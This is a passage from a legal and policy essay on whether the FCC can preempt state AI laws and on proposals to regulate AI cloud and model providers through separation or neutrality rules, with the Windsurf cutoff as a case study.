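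The paragraph 53 inquiry led to a proposed rule in June 2026. The abstract (FCC, 2026) proposes a presumptive limit of 120 days for local governments to act on permits and a cap on their fees, and does not mention AI laws. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), the proposal covers networks that carry both telecommunications and other services, and gives state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a presumptively unlawful rule. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable industry group backed the FCC's power to preempt such regulation. Commissioner Anna Gomez supported asking for comment, but in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) she doubted that section 253 permits blanket preemption by rule, because its text seems to call for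 decisions about particular state laws.

At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The list included no FCC action.

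### Can an agency preempt by declining to regulate?

If a chatbot is an information service, one way to attack state AI laws would be to revive a strategy that Spiwak, president of the policy research group Phoenix Center, calls "preemption by nonregulation". In this strategy, the FCC classifies a service as an information service, reasons that Congress wanted such services unregulated, and concludes that state regulation conflicts with that federal policy.

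The FCC used this reasoning in 2004 for Free World Dialup, a free internet calling service. It argued that a small company could reach the whole world by attaching a server to the internet, and would lose that advantage if it had to satisfy more than 50 regulators. In 2007, the Eighth Circuit accepted FCC preemption of state rules on internet telephone calls, relying on the impossibility exception. In *Charter v. Lange* (2018), the court went further and held that "any state regulation of an information service" conflicts with the federal policy. Taken literally, that would protect chatbots from state AI laws, but it would also protect every online shop from state consumer law. That is a good reason to read the holding in the context of the case, in which Minnesota was trying to regulate a telephone service as it regulated other telephone companies.

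*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is the main obstacle to the strategy. In its 2017 order, the FCC had barred states from imposing any broadband rule stricter than its own. The D.C. Circuit upheld the classification of broadband as an information service but threw out the blanket preemption. Congress had placed the FCC's regulatory powers in the parts of the Act that cover carriers, radio and cable. When the FCC moved broadband out of those parts, it gave up the authority that could have supported preemption. The impossibility exception could not supply that authority, because it helps to divide authority that an agency already has. The court said the FCC might still defeat a particular state law by showing that the law actually undermined the federal order.

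Two other appeals courts followed this reasoning. The Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net neutrality law in 2022, and the Second Circuit upheld a New York law in 2024 that required broadband companies to offer low-income customers a $15 monthly plan.

The attorneys general and Public Knowledge rely on the same principle, that an agency with no power to regulate a service has no power to stop states from regulating it. Spiwak reaches nearly the same legal conclusion, although he wants federal law to displace the states' "patchwork" of AI rules. He thinks the FCC is "highly unlikely" to succeed in doing so, and that stretching the Act could greatly expand the agency's power over other businesses. By contrast, the industry groups that filed in favor of preemption, including the US Chamber of Commerce, defend a role for the FCC.

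The principle must be applied carefully to the older cases. The D.C. Circuit let the FCC preempt state rules on terminals just as the agency was deregulating that equipment, and the 1994 ruling protected the Bell companies' enhanced services from state separation rules although the FCC did not regulate those services as common carriage. But both rulings concerned companies and networks that the FCC did regulate. The terminals had been part of the telephone tariff, and the separation rules determined how telephone companies organized themselves. An AI company that sells a chatbot over someone else's broadband has no such connection to the FCC.

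Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in *Mozilla*, made the best case against the majority. He thought it absurd that the FCC could preempt state law when it regulated heavily but not when it deliberately chose to regulate lightly. He argued that the FCC still had power over broadband because it could return the service to common-carrier regulation whenever it wished. That argument was strong in 2019, but the Sixth Circuit has since held that the FCC cannot make that change, and the FCC never had that option for chatbots. Even a judge who preferred the dissent would therefore have trouble relying on it to hold state AI laws preempted.

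Section 253 gives the FCC a better but narrow basis for preemption. Carr has said it covers laws that block "modern infrastructure", but it protects only the ability to provide a telecommunications service. To be preempted under the FCC's 1997 test, a state rule must "materially inhibit or limit" a company's ability to compete in providing such a service. Industry groups told the FCC that carriers use AI to route calls, detect fraud and repair networks. If a state barred a telephone company from using AI to route calls, and the company could not provide adequate service without it, the FCC would have a plausible case for preempting that one application of the law. The FCC would have no such case against a ban on deepfakes. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it rejected sweeping preemption but accepted a version limited to services that mixed interstate and intrastate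 communications.

The attorneys general also object on constitutional grounds. They argue that if the FCC could preempt every law that touches AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. The Supreme Court requires Congress to be very clear before federal law interferes with how a state runs its own government, and the Sixth Circuit ruled against the FCC on that ground in a 2016 case over city-owned broadband. But most state AI laws regulate private companies, so the objection applies to only some of them, and the wording of section 253 is the more general obstacle to preemption.

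Existing law would make the executive order's assignment even harder to carry out. Section 253 lets the FCC remove state barriers to telecommunications, but it does not let the agency require AI developers to report anything. Congress could supply that authority or preempt state laws itself, which is what Spiwak recommends. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Trahan proposed a weaker form of preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one.

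## Proposals to regulate AI infrastructure and leave applications free

Current law gives the FCC so little power over AI companies that most plans to regulate AI infrastructure would have Congress pass a new law. The plans usually divide the industry into four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing (data centers that rent out computing power), foundation models, and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. The plans would put duties on cloud companies, model companies or both, to keep them from deciding which applications succeed.

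### What the proposals take from the Inquiries

Few of these plans draw directly on the Computer Inquiries. The most explicit is *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), which would require model providers to treat similarly situated customers alike. It cites the 1971 Computer I decision as a precedent, along with the legal scholar Tim Wu's description of the telephone regime as the "first net neutrality rules".

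That description fits the purpose of Computer I better than its method. The FCC wanted to stop carriers from favoring their own computing businesses, and it required them to run those businesses through separate companies. A neutrality rule instead lets one company run both communications and computing, and regulates how it treats its rivals. The duty not to discriminate among telephone customers came from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is also the model for Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute. Their plan is closest to Computer III, which replaced separation with access rules. The FCC twice failed to justify that change in court, so the Inquiries are an awkward precedent for neutrality without separation.

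The Computer Inquiries are a better precedent for separation itself, which is how Vanderbilt University's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) uses them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) more broadly credits separation and nondiscrimination rules between internet transmission and applications with "exceptional growth" in the applications. Blevins's history makes that claim hard to accept without qualification.

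Other writers use telecommunications history more loosely. Lawrence relies on Carterfone and warns that model developers could use restrictive licenses or app stores much as AT&T used its ban on outside equipment. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, draws on the 1996 Act in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) and argues that Congress should regulate how companies behave at chokepoints and avoid defining the technology. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) goes back to the telegraph. Samuel Morse's company, chartered in Maryland in 1846, had to serve customers in the order they came, with exceptions for public emergencies. Ramzanali told the Senate that such lessons were "far from perfect analogs". The lessons support opening a bottleneck to competitors, but they don't help much in deciding where regulated infrastructure ends, which was the problem that occupied the FCC.

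### Which layers, and which regulators

Cloud companies sell raw computing and storage, tools for building and running software, and finished software. A proposal from Vanderbilt University would bar any company that sells the first two from owning AI models, AI applications or finished software that depend on them. A separated Amazon Web Services, for example, could not share staff or board members with Amazon. The plan covers companies of any size but exempts clouds that companies build for their own use, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centers. An agency would decide which of the hundreds of cloud products belong on each side of the separation. The plan adds a neutrality rule because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, a separated platform could still pick its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices.

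Others would treat the cloud as a utility. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes divestiture and a dedicated regulator that would guarantee access to everyone. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) would start with the state commissions that already oversee utilities and have them enforce transparent prices, nondiscrimination and interoperability. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* extends the idea to foundation models.

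Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to impose neutrality on model providers without setting their prices. They leave open whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency should enforce it. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a narrower duty. It would apply only where evidence shows that other companies depend on a provider, and that the provider competes with them and can give them worse service.

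### The draft neutrality statute

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would bar model providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers". The ban would cover price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability and the model versions available. It would protect outside customers from favoritism toward businesses that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as its tiers did not become a way to discriminate.

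The draft would also bar a provider from bundling a model with an unrelated product, favoring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching models or using several at once, or using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that application. The provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on quality of service and on denying service.

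Providers would not have to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on federal sanctions, export-control or security lists. Providers could also comply with court orders and other laws. The exception for misuse is badly drafted. Under it, nothing in the section requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees the provider from a duty to stop misuse, but the provider needs permission to refuse service in order to stop misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan's explanation makes clear that they intended to give that permission, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

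The draft does not reliably leave applications free, because it defines a foundation model too broadly. The definition covers any AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which would seem to include a spam filter. It also sets no minimum size, so a startup that sells its own small model inside an application could owe the same duties as OpenAI.

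### The Windsurf cutoff

Windsurf made a coding agent, software that writes and edits programs on request, and its users relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2025, Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off the company's direct access to Claude models.

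Anthropic gave two explanations, which Ramzanali and Rajan quote from press reports. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, though neither the spokesperson nor Kaplan gave that as a reason.

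Under the draft statute, Anthropic would be a covered provider, and the draft lists cutting off access as a form of discrimination. The first dispute would be over whether Windsurf was "similarly situated" to the coding companies that kept their access. Windsurf bought the same service for the same purpose. Anthropic could answer that no other customer was about to be bought by its main competitor. The draft does not define the phrase, but Windsurf would probably win this point, because if a tie to a competitor were enough to make a customer different, the rule would fail in the cases that Ramzanali and Rajan wrote it for.

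Kaplan's explanation would then be hard to defend, because none of the exceptions covers a refusal to sell to a competitor. The capacity explanation is stronger, because the draft bans only unreasonable discrimination and a provider with a real shortage has to limit someone. But Anthropic would have to explain why it cut off this customer instead of reducing everyone's share. If it gave the freed capacity to Claude Code, it would also break the rule against favoring its own business in a shortage. Anthropic has not said publicly where the capacity went.

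Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf for competitive reasons resembles Western Union's refusal to supply circuits for Telequote IV in the 1960s. Bunker Ramo had to withdraw its service, but Windsurf's product survived. It lost some frustrated users but still had other companies' models to offer. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

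### Telephone lines, clouds and models

A model provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. On the points that mattered most in the Inquiries, the cloud is more like the old telephone line than a model API is, but neither is very similar to it.

| | Local telephone line | Cloud computing | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|
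| Can rivals duplicate it? | Rarely, for most customers | Yes, at great expense | Yes, with a delay of months |
| Is its boundary stable? | Only after the FCC's second attempt, and with exceptions | Partly | No |
| Does its owner compete with its customers? | Yes, where the rules allowed it | Yes, in models and applications | Yes, in applications |
| Does it alter content? | No | As the customer's software directs | Yes, it composes the answer |

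Three companies lead each of the two AI layers, cloud and models. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives Amazon 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. For models, Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of API spending in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The model layer is thus more concentrated, with the top three receiving 88% of spending, compared with 62% of revenue in cloud. But OpenAI had half of the model market at the end of 2023, so many customers evidently could switch.

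They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) report that open-weight developers consistently release models that would have led the field six months earlier. Ramzanali and Rajan list open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a company that will not use a Chinese model still has alternatives.

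Goldstein and Salib also explain that such substitutes keep appearing because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a follower can soon match an earlier leader for a fraction of the price. If the cost of laying railroad track had fallen that fast, they argue, a second railroad could soon have competed with the first. They add that training costs are small relative to demand. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

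This is a strong argument about models, but Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out cloud computing and the effects of one company owning several layers. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem, because those models still need chips and data centers, which a few large companies control. A startup that replaces Claude with an open model may still have to run it on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

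The boundary is hard to draw for both layers. Vanderbilt University concedes that nobody can currently separate raw computing from the tools sold with it, so it draws the line above both. But cloud companies also offer other companies' models through their platforms, and the agency would have to decide whether that service is a platform or a model. The line between models and applications is moving faster. Model providers now sell tool use and business controls along with the bare model. Each addition moves some work from applications into the API, much as cheap memory brought data processing into the Dataspeed terminal.

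Lawrence points out that telephone networks are passive pipes, while a model produces content. A neutrality rule can partly avoid this objection because it governs the terms of sale, not the model's answers. A provider can charge two customers the same price whatever the model writes for them. Equal quality is harder to check. Besanson and Celani suggest repeated tests that compare the access outside customers get with the access the provider's own application gets. A gap of more than 15% in delays or refused requests that lasted a week would call for an explanation. These tests would catch the kind of delay that worried the FCC in Computer III, but not slightly worse answers.

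Nie and colleagues would regulate the cloud but not the services above it, because computing power is uniform and easy to meter. States that tried to treat search engines and social media as common carriers faced legal challenges because those services are personalized. However, the FCC's test in Computer II sorted services by what they did to information, and a cloud would not count as a basic service either, since it stores and processes customers' information. The AI proposals instead choose their targets by market power.

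### When discrimination pays

A company that owns both layers has a financial reason to harm a customer it competes with only if enough of that customer's users would switch to the company's own product. Suppose a model provider earns $8 a month in API profit from each user of a rival's coding tool, and $20 from each user of its own. It slows the rival's tool, and 300 users leave. If 100 of them move to the provider's tool and 200 choose tools that run on other companies' models, the provider gains $2,000 a month and loses $2,400. If 200 move to the provider's tool, it gains $4,000 and still loses $2,400.

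*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a companion to the essay with Celani, models the same trade-off formally. In the model, the provider's incentive to discriminate grows with the profit on its own application and with how much model quality matters to users. It shrinks as API prices rise and as rivals find it easier to leave. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI already meet all four of the paper's conditions for regulation, one of which is a measured gap in service. But Besanson derived the gaps from parameters set partly by judgment, and leaves actual measurement to future work.

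Some direct evidence of discrimination comes from the cloud layer. Ramzanali and Rajan report an FTC finding that a large cloud company prioritized the needs of a model developer it had partnered with over a startup's access to leading chips. For models, the public evidence is mostly the Windsurf case and a January 2026 report that Anthropic had curtailed xAI's use of Claude through another coding tool, Cursor. These cases justify auditing providers, but they are too few to show how common discrimination is.

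### Integration and timing

American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* objects that the cloud industry's present structure lowers costs, and argues that regulators should use existing antitrust law against specific bad practices. Even Wheeler accepts that integration across layers can improve efficiency, performance and safety. Supporters of separation have not measured what users would lose. Vanderbilt University argues mainly that shareholders might gain and that an independent cloud company could attract customers who dislike buying from a competitor. Separation might also reduce competition among models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI. A law barring cloud companies from such investments would have forced both startups to seek that money elsewhere.

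Antitrust law is a poor substitute for a neutrality rule. Narechania and Sitaraman note that cases take years, and that in *linkLine* (2009) the Supreme Court found AT&T had no duty to sell wholesale access to competing internet providers. A company in Windsurf's position would probably lose a similar case. A neutrality rule would also preserve the benefits of integration. Its weakness, they acknowledge, is that the regulator has to monitor conduct or wait for companies to complain about their supplier, which they may be afraid to do.

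Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about models for now, because the prospect of temporary high profits encourages companies to innovate. They object most strongly to regulating price and quality. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate, and that delay gives the leaders time to entrench themselves. That reply is weak for models, because market shares have shifted since 2023.

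Both sides see that models are becoming easier to replace. Goldstein and Salib take this to mean that competition is working, while Wheeler expects falling profits on models to push providers into applications, as AT&T moved into local service when long-distance calls became a commodity. Wheeler's prediction seems right, since *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes all three leading providers building or buying applications. But a provider has less power over the applications it competes with if its model is easy to replace.

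Ramzanali and Rajan have a better answer to the point that the leading provider keeps changing. A provider that leads for only a few months can still do lasting harm to a startup, so Ramzanali would apply the rule to every provider. Five days is too little time to rebuild a product around another model, even when good ones exist. A required notice period would prevent much of that harm with less burden than full neutrality, but the draft does not include one.

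Rules made early may also stop working as costs change. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modeled a provider that sells to two competing application companies. Policies that increased price competition between the two companies helped consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data were high. Thinner profit margins gave the companies less reason to spend on adapting the provider's AI model, which could lower quality. The provider in the study doesn't compete with its customers, so the study doesn't test a neutrality rule, but its results are a good reason to review any rule as computing gets cheaper. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms, to generative AI services.

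### Refusing dangerous uses

A telephone company can serve everyone because it doesn't have to judge what callers say. Lawrence notes that the three largest American mobile carriers together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day, and takes this as evidence that competition and security are compatible. But an AI model might itself give someone instructions for a weapon, so the provider has to detect and block some requests.

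Narechania and Sitaraman recommend equal access to models, but they also suggest that liability for harmful uses could make cloud and model providers screen their users. A liable provider will want to turn away the customers it knows least about, and many of those will be the new companies that equal access is supposed to help. Cloud providers face the same conflict between equal access and screening. Amazon suspended the social network Parler from its cloud service after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying that Parler could not effectively remove content that incited violence. Nie and colleagues think no private company should make such decisions alone.

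A corrected misuse exception would let a provider refuse a dangerous customer, but some models may be too dangerous to sell even to law-abiding customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners in a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft covers the availability of model versions, so an excluded company could complain. Anthropic would then have to argue that the restriction was reasonable or that it prevented security incidents.

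Besanson would presume such a restriction lawful if the provider publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publishes the technical conditions for a wider release. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these conditions, partly because the partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. The second condition is the most useful, because a provider that used safety as an excuse to exclude competitors would fail it. To apply the conditions, a regulator would need to know how dangerous a model is and who has a legitimate need for it. Ramzanali's proposal for mandatory government testing before release would help the regulator assess the danger, but the regulator would still have to decide which customers to trust.
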